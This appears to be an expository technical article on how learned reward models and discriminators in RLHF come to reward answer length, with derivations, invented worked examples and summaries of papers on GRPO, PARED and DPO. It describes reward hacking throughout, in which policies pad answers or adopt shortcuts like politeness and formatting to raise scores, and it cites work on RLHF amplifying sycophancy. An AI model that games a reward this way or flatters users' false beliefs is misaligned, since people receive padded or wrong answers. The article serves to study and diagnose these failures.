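# Response length as a shortcut in learned reward and discriminator scores

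## How a learned score trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers people well. A second model is trained on human preferences or example answers to score the language model's answers, and training then pushes the language model toward answers with higher scores. If scores tend to rise with length, the language model can raise its score by writing longer answers, whether or not they are better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) counts this length bias among the method's unexpected difficulties.

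A prompt might ask why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. One answer explains that starch recrystallises more quickly in the cold, and stops after 80 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Another gives the same cause, adds advice on storage and freezing, and repeats itself at the end, reaching 400 tokens. Someone who only wanted the cause spends time reading 320 extra tokens. Someone with a loaf to keep benefits from some of them, but the repetition helps nobody. A good score would depend on what the tokens do for the reader, and length would count only through that. Whether a fitted score behaves this way depends on the data behind it and on what the fitting rewards.

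### Supervised fine-tuning

Training usually begins without a score. Developers collect demonstrations, which are example answers by people or a stronger model, and train the language model to reproduce them. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y to a prompt x. This first stage, supervised fine-tuning, minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over the demonstrations. Because the model writes one token at a time, the log probability is a sum over the answer's tokens, and the model learns to predict each token from everything before it. Lambert explains that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it skips the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions.

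The policy also learns to predict the token that marks the end of an answer, so it learns from the demonstrations when to stop as well as what to write. By the end of this stage, its answers have a typical length.

Supervised fine-tuning yields no number with which to rate a new answer. For that, developers fit a score.

### Reward models and discriminators

A reward model learns from preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes labellers who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The usual way to turn such pairs into a score is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

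P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Fitting minimises −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over the pairs, where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one, so every pair pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's. The reward model that computes r is normally a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number for the whole answer. The token count is not a separate input, but the model processes the full text. If the chosen answers in the data tend to be longer, a score that rises with length will lower the loss, and the scores of reward models fitted to real preferences often do rise with length.

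This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The two answers in a pair always share a prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero. This fixes one overall constant but leaves the scores of answers to different prompts only loosely comparable.

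A discriminator needs no preferences at all. It is a classifier that receives a mixture of demonstrations and the policy's own answers, and estimates the probability D that a given answer is a demonstration. Fitting it means maximising

E_demonstrations[log D] + E_policy[log(1 − D)],

where E stands for an average. The first term grows when D is high on demonstrations, the second when D is low on the policy's answers. Turn the sign around and this is the ordinary logistic loss.

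Training a policy against such a classifier comes from work on simulated control tasks. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used it to make simulated bodies move the way an expert controller moved them. Their D is high for the policy's own samples, so they train the policy to lower log D. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, apply the idea to language models in a method called PARED. Their D is high for demonstrations instead, and they use log D as the policy's reward. An answer with D = 0.9 gets a reward of −0.11, one with D = 0.5 gets −0.69, and one with D = 0.1 gets −2.30.

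PARED's discriminator uses eight numbers per answer and has no access to the text. The numbers are another language model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, five proportions that describe the topic, and the length in tokens divided by 2,048. The two answers about bread would have length values of 0.04 and 0.20. The classifier is a logistic regression on these eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so anyone can look up the weight on length.

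The best possible discriminator has a simple form. For answers with a given set of features,

D* = q_demo / (q_demo + q_policy),

where q_demo and q_policy measure how common such answers are among the demonstrations and among the policy's answers. Suppose length were the only feature. Say that answers of around 400 tokens make up 30% of the demonstrations and 10% of the policy's output, while answers of around 80 tokens make up 5% and 20%. Then D* is 0.75 for the long answer about bread and 0.20 for the short one, and the rewards are −0.29 and −1.61. The long answer leads by 1.32, and nobody has yet asked whether it explains staleness any better. A preference label at least records somebody's judgement of two answers. The discriminator's label records only where an answer came from, and any feature that separates the two sources will do to predict it.

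### One round of on-policy optimisation

With a score in hand, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π,

where r is the reward model's output or log D. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model π_ref, usually the policy as it stood before this stage, by averaging log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own answers. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out, programs fold the penalty into the reward of each answer:

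r(x, y) − β(log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)).

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, by an amount that depends on the scale of the score. If training has raised the log probability of some answer by 20, the penalty on that answer is 0.2 at β = 0.01, the value in PARED. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of length in RLHF, uses β = 0.04 as its standard setting, which gives a penalty of 0.8. A penalty of 0.2 would offset little of the invented lead of 1.32 above. The formula also has no term for length, so it penalizes answers that are improbable under the reference model whether they are long or short.

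Training then repeats one round many times (1,250 policy updates in the main PARED runs).

1. Sample. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. PARED draws four per prompt, each at most 2,048 tokens long.
2. Score. The learned score assigns each finished answer one number, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. Update. The program compares each answer's reward with a baseline, then changes the policy's weights so that answers above the baseline become more probable and answers below it less so.

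If the four rewards for a prompt are −0.3, −0.5, −1.2 and −1.6, their mean is −0.9, so the update makes the first two answers more likely and the other two less likely. PARED uses this group mean as its baseline, in an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). InstructGPT and Singhal and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), where a separate model predicts the expected reward. In both algorithms, the learned score is a single number for the whole answer, so it gives no information about which sentences raised or lowered it.

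After each update, the updated policy writes new answers for the next round. This makes the optimisation on-policy and is the main difference from supervised fine-tuning, where the demonstrations stay the same throughout. A habit that became more probable in one round appears more often in the next round's samples, where its probability can rise again.

A score can also improve answers without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the program returns the one with the highest score. Wiliński and colleagues try this with N = 16. Scoring by D or log D selects the same answer, because the logarithm preserves their order. The choice matters in training because the update depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, and a step from D = 0.1 to 0.2 raises log D as much as a step from 0.4 to 0.8. Best-of-N can only pick from what the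 policy already writes, so if the sixteen answers run from 60 to 300 tokens, the selected one lies in that range however strongly the score favours length. On-policy optimisation shifts the range itself.

### Frozen and refitted scores

The learned score can stay fixed during training or change along with the policy. Developers fit a frozen discriminator once, on demonstrations and answers from the starting policy, and don't update it afterward. Online refitting adds a step between sampling and scoring. In PARED, the program adds the new answers and their matching demonstrations to a buffer, refits the discriminator, and scores the batch with the refitted version. Each refit gives half the weight to the original data and half to the buffer, which covers the last 30 steps and counts older answers less. Refitting starts after a five-step warm-up, and the discriminator does not change during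 the policy update.

Freezing the discriminator fixes only the score. The policy still writes new answers every round and learns from them, as it does under a refitted discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues compare the two approaches, starting both arms from the same policy, with the same features and the same procedure for fitting the first discriminator, so that the arms differ only in the later refits. The reason to refit is that D* depends on what the policy currently writes, so a discriminator fitted to the policy's old answers goes out of date.

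Reward models usually stay frozen because refitting one on the policy's current answers requires people to compare those answers, which takes time and money. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* notes that collecting comparisons, training a new reward model and training a new policy can be repeated indefinitely, but most of its own comparisons were of answers from the supervised models. A discriminator takes far less time and money to refit, because its labels only mark which answers the policy wrote, and the training program can add them automatically.

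### Score–length correlation and AUC

To find out whether a score follows length, researchers compute the Pearson correlation between the two over some set of answers. With lengths L and scores s, and bars for their means,

ρ = Σ(L − L̄)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(L − L̄)² · Σ(s − s̄)²).

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for points on a rising straight line and 0 for no linear relation. Its value depends heavily on which answers are included. Here are six invented answers, three to a factual question (A) and three to a request for a plan (B).

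| Prompt | Length in tokens | Score | Score with 6 added for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 120 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 380 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 400 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 420 | 2 | 8 |

Within each prompt, the correlation between length and score is exactly 1, because the longer answer always scores higher, by the same step. When all six answers are pooled, the correlation is −0.82 for the first column of scores, because the answers to B are long and happen to score low, and +0.92 for the second. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same for both columns because it only compares answers to the same prompt. A pooled correlation therefore mixes the score's response to length with each prompt's offset, and can even have the wrong sign.

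The within-prompt correlation between length and score is more relevant to training, at least under GRPO, which compares an answer only with others to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues measure it directly by computing the Pearson coefficient within each set of eight answers to the same input, then averaging across sets. Wiliński and colleagues, who train one policy to answer both adults and children and fit a discriminator for each audience, report a coefficient per audience, once over held-out answers and once over a training batch. The two papers measure different things, so their figures are not directly comparable.

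The second measure, AUC (area under the curve), applies only to discriminators. It is the probability that the discriminator scores a randomly drawn demonstration above a randomly drawn answer from the policy. An AUC of 1 means the discriminator ranks every demonstration above every policy answer, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

An AUC below 0.5 means that the discriminator usually scores the policy's answers as more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. At an AUC of 0.2, the policy's answer outscores the demonstration in four random pairs out of five. A discriminator freshly fitted to the current answers should rarely end up far below 0.5, since reversing the signs of its weights would fit the data better. A discriminator fitted long ago can easily fall that low if the policy has since pushed some feature past its level in the demonstrations.

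An AUC near 0.5 is only limited evidence that the policy's answers resemble the demonstrations. PARED's logistic discriminator cannot distinguish the two sets once they have the same averages for the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, even if they differ in other ways.

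## Why a policy lengthens its answers when the score rises with length

A learned score that relies on length does little damage when it only ranks a fixed set of answers. It can do more when a policy trains on it, but the score's predictive power alone doesn't determine whether it will.

### Predictive, controllable and valid features

A feature is predictive if it helps to guess the label in the fitting data, which may be a preference or the source of an answer. It is controllable if the policy can easily change it without changing the quality of the answer. It is a valid target if the designer wants it for its own sake, so that producing more of it, or matching a level of it, counts as improvement. Fitting a score rewards only prediction, because neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the discriminator's loss has a term for how hard a feature is to produce or whether anyone wants more of it.

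| Feature | Predicts the label? | Cheap for the policy to change? | Valid target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Often | Yes, by repeating a point or adding caveats | Rarely, unless the task sets a length |
| Factual accuracy | Yes, where labellers can check the facts | No, the policy has to get the facts right | Yes |
| Politeness | Often | Yes, with a few stock phrases | Up to a point |
| Bullet points | Often | Yes, by breaking up the same sentences | Only where the content is a list |

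These entries are judgements, and some would change with the task. If the prompt asks for a 100-word summary, length is a valid target, but the score should then favour answers close to 100 words rather than longer ones. Accuracy is the safest of the four features for a score to depend on, because making an answer more accurate improves it. However, a policy can easily adopt a confident tone that makes an answer seem accurate, and a labeller who can't check the facts may reward it.

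A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label and lets the policy raise the score without making the improvement the score is meant to measure. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list verbosity, politeness and formatting among the usual cases. They suggest that such traits survive when fitting compresses many criteria into one number, and that policies drift toward them because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. This is a hypothesis, but the claim about ease is hard to dispute for length, since a policy can lengthen an answer about why bread goes stale by repeating the cause at the end, without knowing anything more about bread.

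### Why fixed data hide the problem

Researchers usually check a fitted score on held-out answers, which were not used in the fitting. The lengths of these answers reflect the question and the writer's habits, so length predicts the label about as well as it did in the fitting data, and a score that relies on length passes the check. The held-out set contains no answers that a writer lengthened to raise the score, so the check doesn't test how the score handles them.

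A discriminator that separates two sources well can still be weak at ranking answers from one of them. Wiliński and colleagues trained PARED's discriminators to separate demonstrations by GPT-5.1 from answers by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. On held-out prompts, the AUC was 0.833 for the adult audience and 0.910 for the child audience. But when they used the same scores to pick the best of sixteen GPT-OSS-20B answers, a judge model preferred the pick to a random other candidate in only 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. The sixteen candidates were rather alike, which probably explains part of the gap. The AUC also measures only how well the scores separate the two sources, which is a different task from separating good and bad answers from one source. The result doesn't show how much length contributed.

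In on-policy optimisation, the policy's answers also change in response to the score. The result is usually called Goodhart's law, which Wang and colleagues give in its popular wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The training objective gives a more exact answer than this law, which doesn't specify which features will change, in which direction or by how much.

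### The policy that maximises the penalised score

Write s for the learned score. If the policy could be any distribution over answers at all, the penalised objective E[s] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) would be largest at a policy with a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(s(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the reference policy with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its score. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Substituting the definition of π* into the objective and rearranging yields, for any policy π,

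E_π[s] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the right-hand side is largest when π = π*. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution. Dymetman recounts how researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and language modelling arrived at it largely independently.

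We write η for 1/β, so a larger η means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. The following example uses an invented prompt, three possible answers and η = 10.

| Length in tokens | Reference probability | Score | exp(10 × score) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.60 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 2.72 | 0.38 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 7.39 | 0.34 |

Mean length rises from 148 tokens to 235. The three answers are the same as before, and only their probabilities have changed.

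### From correlation to growth in length

The same form shows how fast mean length moves as η increases. With L for length, the mean under the reweighted policy is

E_η[L] = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(η s(x, y)) · L(y) / Z(η).

Differentiating the exponential in the numerator brings down a factor of s, which gives E_η[L·s]. Differentiating Z(η) in the denominator gives −E_η[L] · E_η[s]. The two together are the definition of a covariance:

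dE_η[L]/dη = Cov_η(L, s) = ρ · σ_L · σ_s.

Here ρ is the correlation between score and length, and the two σ terms are their standard deviations, all for answers to one prompt under the current reweighted policy. Replacing L with s turns the covariance into a variance, which cannot be negative, so the mean score never falls as η grows. Mean length, however, rises if ρ is positive and falls if ρ is negative.

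The covariance has to be current because it changes as η grows. In the table above, it rises from 6.6 tokens per unit of η at the start to 10.0 at η = 10, because the reweighting has evened out the probabilities of short and long answers. If η kept growing, nearly all the probability would end up on the 400-token answer, so length would hardly vary and the covariance would fall toward zero. A correlation measured before training therefore predicts early changes in length better than late ones.

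In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but they prove the corresponding result for any bounded property of an answer. They show that the total change in a property from the reference policy to π* equals its covariance with exp(ηs) under the reference policy, divided by Z. For small η, this is approximately η times the property's covariance with the score. For large η, a few rare answers with extreme scores can dominate the exponential and even reverse the direction of the change. A few very short answers with very high scores could in principle make the policy's answers shorter on average, even if the score generally rises with length.

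They also tested whether the sign predicts how agreement changes under selection. For each question in a set containing users' mistaken beliefs, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models. Agreement had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they applied best-of-N selection to a different model's answers, agreement became more common as N grew on those questions and less common on the rest. This supports the predicted direction under selection. The evidence for on-policy training is thinner, consisting of a single comparison in which a PPO-trained model agreed with false beliefs more often than the model it started from.

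Training changes a policy in many small steps, and a similar formula applies to each one. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) treats a round as a small exponential reweighting of the current policy, so the mean of any feature changes by approximately the step size times the feature's covariance with the reward. In biology, this is the selection term of the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait's average to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation with finite lists of prompts and answers, small enough for exact calculation. In that simulation, adding up the covariances round by round reproduces the whole course of a trait during training.

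### An illustrative calculation

An invented example shows how to convert a correlation ρ between length and score into tokens. Suppose that the starting policy's answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 150 tokens in length (σ_L) and 0.5 units in score (σ_s), and that η = 10. Suppose also that length and score are jointly normal, meaning that their scatter plot is an elliptical cloud. This assumption simplifies the calculation because exponential reweighting then moves the centre of the cloud without changing its shape. The covariance therefore stays constant, and the change in mean length is η · ρ · σ_L · σ_s.

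If a policy starts with a mean length of 300 tokens and the correlation is 0.94, the mean would rise by 10 × 0.94 × 150 × 0.5 = 705 tokens, to 1,005. With a correlation of 0.2, it would rise by 150 tokens, to 450. The higher correlation is plausible, since Wiliński and colleagues measured values of 0.92 to 0.98 in one frozen discriminator.

In both cases, the score rises by 2.5 units and the KL divergence from the reference policy is 12.5. The penalty is therefore the same for a policy whose answers have more than tripled in length as for one whose answers have grown by half. The correlation only determines how much a given movement away from the reference policy lengthens the answers. Even the weak correlation lengthens them by half at this divergence, so a designer can't dismiss a coefficient of 0.2 as noise.

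### Why real runs stop short

Training moves the policy toward the optimum, but few runs reach it. PARED uses a β of 0.01, so η is 100. With the invented standard deviations and a correlation of 0.94, the optimum would add 7,050 tokens, more than three times PARED's cap of 2,048.

The number of updates is one limit on how far the policy can shift toward longer answers. In the illustrative case, the mean score rises by five standard deviations, and the starting policy would produce an answer scoring that high about once in 3.5 million attempts. PARED samples only four answers per prompt, so its policy can get that far only through small shifts that gradually make longer answers common enough to sample, and training stops after a fixed number of updates. Shapira and colleagues also note that PPO approximates the ideal optimum only near convergence and with a sufficiently flexible model.

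Length caps also shrink the covariance, because answers that pile up against a cap vary less in length, which lowers σ_L. Singhal and colleagues give this as the likely reason that length had little room to grow in one of their settings, technical questions from StackExchange. The starting policy's answers there already averaged 203 tokens, close to the limit, and PPO raised the average only to 257. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, PPO raised the average from 100 to 230.

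A discriminator's reward, log D, also flattens as it nears its upper limit of zero. Raising D from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.59 to the reward, going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.10, and going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.01. If longer answers bring D close to 1, their rewards barely differ and σ_s shrinks. The correlation between score and length can stay at 0.94 while the pull on length weakens, because the pull also depends on how much score and length still vary.

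### Selection from a fixed pool

Best-of-N has its own version of the covariance result. Let U be the fraction of the policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Shapira and colleagues show that selecting the best of N changes mean length by

N · Cov(L, U^(N−1)).

This formula describes the selection exactly, with no assumption about convergence. As N grows, the highest-scoring answers are more likely to be selected, so if those are the long ones, the selected answers get longer.

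Best-of-n selection limits this effect because it can only choose among the answers sampled. The best of sixteen draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so in the illustrative case best-of-16 would add about 249 tokens if the correlation between score and length were 0.94, and 53 if it were 0.2. Matching the five standard deviations of the penalised optimum would take about two million answers per prompt.

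Reweighting a finite sample has the same limit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the penalised optimum without training a policy, by drawing 8,192 answers per prompt and weighting each by the exponential of its score. No matter how large the weights are, the result cannot include an answer longer than the longest one drawn.

Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt from the starting policy and kept the longest, which sets the upper limit on length for best-of-8. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens, while on-policy training using PPO with a learned reward reached 230. On RLCD, a set of dialogues, the longest of eight averaged 117 tokens and PPO's answers averaged 94. So on-policy training can produce longer answers than selection from a small fixed pool, but it doesn't always do so.

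### Why a correlation cannot show that growth is worthless

The derivation does not depend on why long answers score higher. Good answers may tend to be longer because a fuller explanation needs more words. In that case, the covariance would be positive, the policy would lengthen its answers, and readers would be better off. Singhal and colleagues note that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise if longer answers are more informative.

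One hypothetical score awards 0.1 for each useful point in an answer, and another awards 0.002 per token regardless of content. If the starting policy always uses exactly 50 tokens per point, the two scores are equal for every answer it writes, and both correlate perfectly with length. They differ once the policy adds 50 tokens of repetition to an answer, which raises the second score by 0.1 and leaves the first unchanged. A policy trained on the first score will then lengthen its answers only while it has useful points to add, but one trained on the second can keep lengthening them until it reaches the length cap.

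A correlation with length can also come from some third feature. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of features, with a weight p_L on length and weights p_j on the others, f_j. Then

Cov(L, s) = p_L · Var(L) + Σ p_j · Cov(L, f_j).

Even when p_L is zero, answers will get longer if length tends to accompany something the score rewards. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* describes this as the case expected to matter most in its framework. A reward model that gives more reward for formatting may also raise the rewards of longer answers, because they contain more formatting. In the simulation from *Trait Hitchhiking*, each answer's reward stayed fixed while the experimenters varied which answers had the trait. The trait's course varied even though the rewards followed the same course every time, so the trait could spread or fade without itself affecting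 the reward.

Length can also change during training for reasons unrelated to the score, so a rise in mean length is weak evidence that the score rewards longer answers. A high correlation between length and score is also weak evidence about the value of the extra tokens.

### The padding test

To find out whether a score pays for length as such, someone has to change the length and nothing else. Take an answer y, write a padded version y⁺ with the same content in more tokens, and score both. The effect per extra token is

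(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y)) / (L(y⁺) − L(y)),

averaged over many answers. Condensing an answer with its content held fixed runs the same test in the other direction. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* defines a similar quantity for features in general and calls it a counterfactual price: the average drop in score when one deletes a feature from an answer and keeps every other character.

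That definition suits bullet markers, which can be removed without changing the sentences. Length is harder, because removing tokens always removes characters, and someone has to judge whether the content has survived. Padding also affects quality. An answer that gives the cause of staleness twice is slightly worse than one that gives it once, so a score that tracked what readers want should drop a little. A rise would be strong evidence against the score, but a drop wouldn't clear it, because the score may penalise clumsy repetition while still rewarding smoother kinds of padding. Condensing avoids some of this problem. One can cut only the repetition at the end of the 400-token answer about bread and check whether the score goes down.

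One can measure the direct effect of length on the PARED discriminator's score without writing new text, by raising the length value and holding the other seven features fixed. Padding a real answer might also change its helpfulness rating, so measuring the full effect still requires rewriting the answer and rescoring it.

In work surveyed by Wang and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found that process reward models, which score each step in a chain of reasoning, gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic stayed the same. Such a score rewards length directly, so a policy could raise it by writing longer steps without reasoning any better.

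The padding test and the correlation can disagree in either direction. Suppose a policy's longest answers mostly wander off the subject. The score may be lower for wandering answers but still rise a little with each added token, leaving the correlation between length and score near zero. Training would first make the wandering answers rarer. Among the remaining answers, longer ones would then score higher, and length would begin to grow even though the original correlation was near zero. The policy will also lengthen its answers in the opposite case, where the correlation is strong but padding alone doesn't raise the score.

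Even when a test shows that padding raises the score, a policy trained on that score may add useful storage advice along with the repetition, since both raise the score. Telling them apart requires reading the answers, or at least comparing the policy's long answers with condensed versions.

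## Length changes that the score does not cause

The form of the reward, the loss, the training data and the task can each make answers longer or shorter, even if the score does not depend on length.

### Rewards added up step by step

In the simulated control tasks where discriminators first served as rewards, the discriminator scores every action, and the program adds up the rewards over an episode (one run of the task). *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the sign of these rewards affects how long episodes last. Suppose D, the discriminator's output, is high for demonstrations. A common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so a policy can gain by prolonging the episode. With log D, which is never positive, a policy can gain by ending the episode early. Both setups implicitly assign zero value to everything after an episode ends.

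In one example, an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy steps back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. The best discriminator between the two outputs 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. If the reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output, these steps earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount of 0.99 per step, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The detour earns more because stepping back lets the policy collect the first reward twice.

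Kostrikov and colleagues also tested the effect of the reward's sign alone. They replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.69 at every step and carries no information about the expert. On Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to stay upright, the policy still reached about a third of the expert's reward. The same form of reward failed completely on tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, despite 600 human demonstrations. They fix this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that stopping no longer gets zero reward by default.

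PARED gives each answer a single reward, log D, which is always negative. If D = 0.5, the reward is −0.69 whatever the answer's length. The negative sign has no effect because GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels any constant added to all four rewards. If PARED instead gave log D as a reward for every token, an answer with D = 0.5 throughout would total −69 after 100 tokens and −693 after 1,000, and the policy would learn to stop almost at once. A constant added per token would not cancel, since longer answers would accumulate more of it. Summing scores over the steps of a chain of reasoning can therefore cause the same problem.

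### Dividing the loss by answer length

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then averages the loss over the answer's tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argues that this averaging biases answer length.

GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length in tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore has a weight of −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, and −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. The update pushes down the short answer's log probability with ten times the weight it applies to the long one's. For right answers with an advantage of +1, it pushes up the short answer's log probability with ten times the weight. Compared with a loss that isn't divided by length, GRPO favours longer wrong answers and shorter right ones.

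The effect on mean length depends on the mix of answers. The example below uses three invented answers to one question, all equally likely at the start. The right answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The example omits division by the standard deviation, which would rescale all three advantages equally.

| Answer | Advantage | Advantage divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 300 tokens | +0.667 | +0.0022 |
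| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.333 | −0.0033 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.333 | −0.0003 |

As in the previous section, we model one update as a small exponential reweighting. With a step of 0.1 and advantages that are not divided by response length, mean length falls from 467 tokens to 461, because the wrong answers are longer on average. When the advantages are divided by length, and the step is made 467 times larger to keep the updates comparable, mean length rises to 476. The rewards are identical in both cases and correlate negatively with length, so a designer who checked only that correlation would wrongly predict that GRPO shortens responses.

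Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). It divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on maths questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Length rose along with reward under both methods. Under GRPO, it kept rising after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, with no loss of reasoning performance. Dividing by length therefore seems to explain part of the growth in length but not all of it.

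All five open-source PPO programs examined also divide by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't include this step. A team can therefore have this bias without using GRPO. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that correcting the bias makes the gradient estimates noisier.

Two other papers weakly support the same conclusion. *R²PO* (2026) uses 100 school maths questions to compare a base model before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right ones stayed at 212. With so few questions, a 14-token increase could easily be noise. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a variant of supervised fine-tuning that used both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than one that used only right answers.

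Researchers disagree about how much dividing by length matters in plain GRPO. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) consider its effect "not very significant" in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance. They find a larger effect in GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. Clipping removes an answer's influence on the update once the policy has moved too far on it. In their account, GSPO's usual settings clip more wrong answers than right ones, so the preference for short right answers dominates.

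They trained the same vision-language model twice, changing only the loss, and its answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. They then multiplied each answer's GSPO loss by its length to undo GSPO's division by length. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter text model, this raised the average length of validation answers from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens and accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 11.8% to 14.7%.

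Removing GRPO's division by answer length doesn't always shorten answers. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, and *HISPO* (2026) points out that this gives long answers more total weight than GRPO does. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports consistently longer answers under DAPO's loss, without a reliable gain in accuracy. One would expect this if correct answers in a group tend to be longer, because an update that isn't divided by each answer's length follows the covariance between length and reward.

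The number of updates per batch can change whether answers get longer or shorter during training, even when the reward is the same. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) describes preliminary runs in which answers got shorter and accuracy fell with sixteen updates on each batch of sampled answers. With only one update per batch, length rose steadily and accuracy did not fall.

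### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and samples no new answers. It rearranges the formula for the best penalised policy so that the score becomes β log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so drops out of the Bradley–Terry loss, which becomes

−log σ(β[log π(y_c | x)/π_ref(y_c | x) − log π(y_r | x)/π_ref(y_r | x)]).

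Training lowers this loss on a fixed set of chosen and rejected answers. An answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so raising every token's log probability by 0.01 adds 4 to the total for a 400-token answer and only 0.8 for an 80-token one. If the chosen answers are systematically longer, the easiest way to lower the loss is often to make long answers more probable. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason DPO encourages verbosity. By the same argument, training lowers the log probability of a long rejected answer by a large amount.

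*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) claimed to be the first work to identify length sensitivity in the optimisation itself. Its modified loss shortened outputs by 10–40% and improved performance, which suggests that some of the extra length under ordinary DPO was useless. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) is usually cited for a more extreme effect, in which the policy writes answers longer than any it trained on.

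*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) links its own runaway answers to that effect. In 300 answers of more than 1,000 words to one set of questions, 95% of the sentences repeated one or two others. In another test, a 1,741-word answer gave its choice near the start and then repeated one sentence 23 times. On-policy optimisation would at least score such an answer, whereas DPO trains only on fixed pairs of answers collected beforehand.

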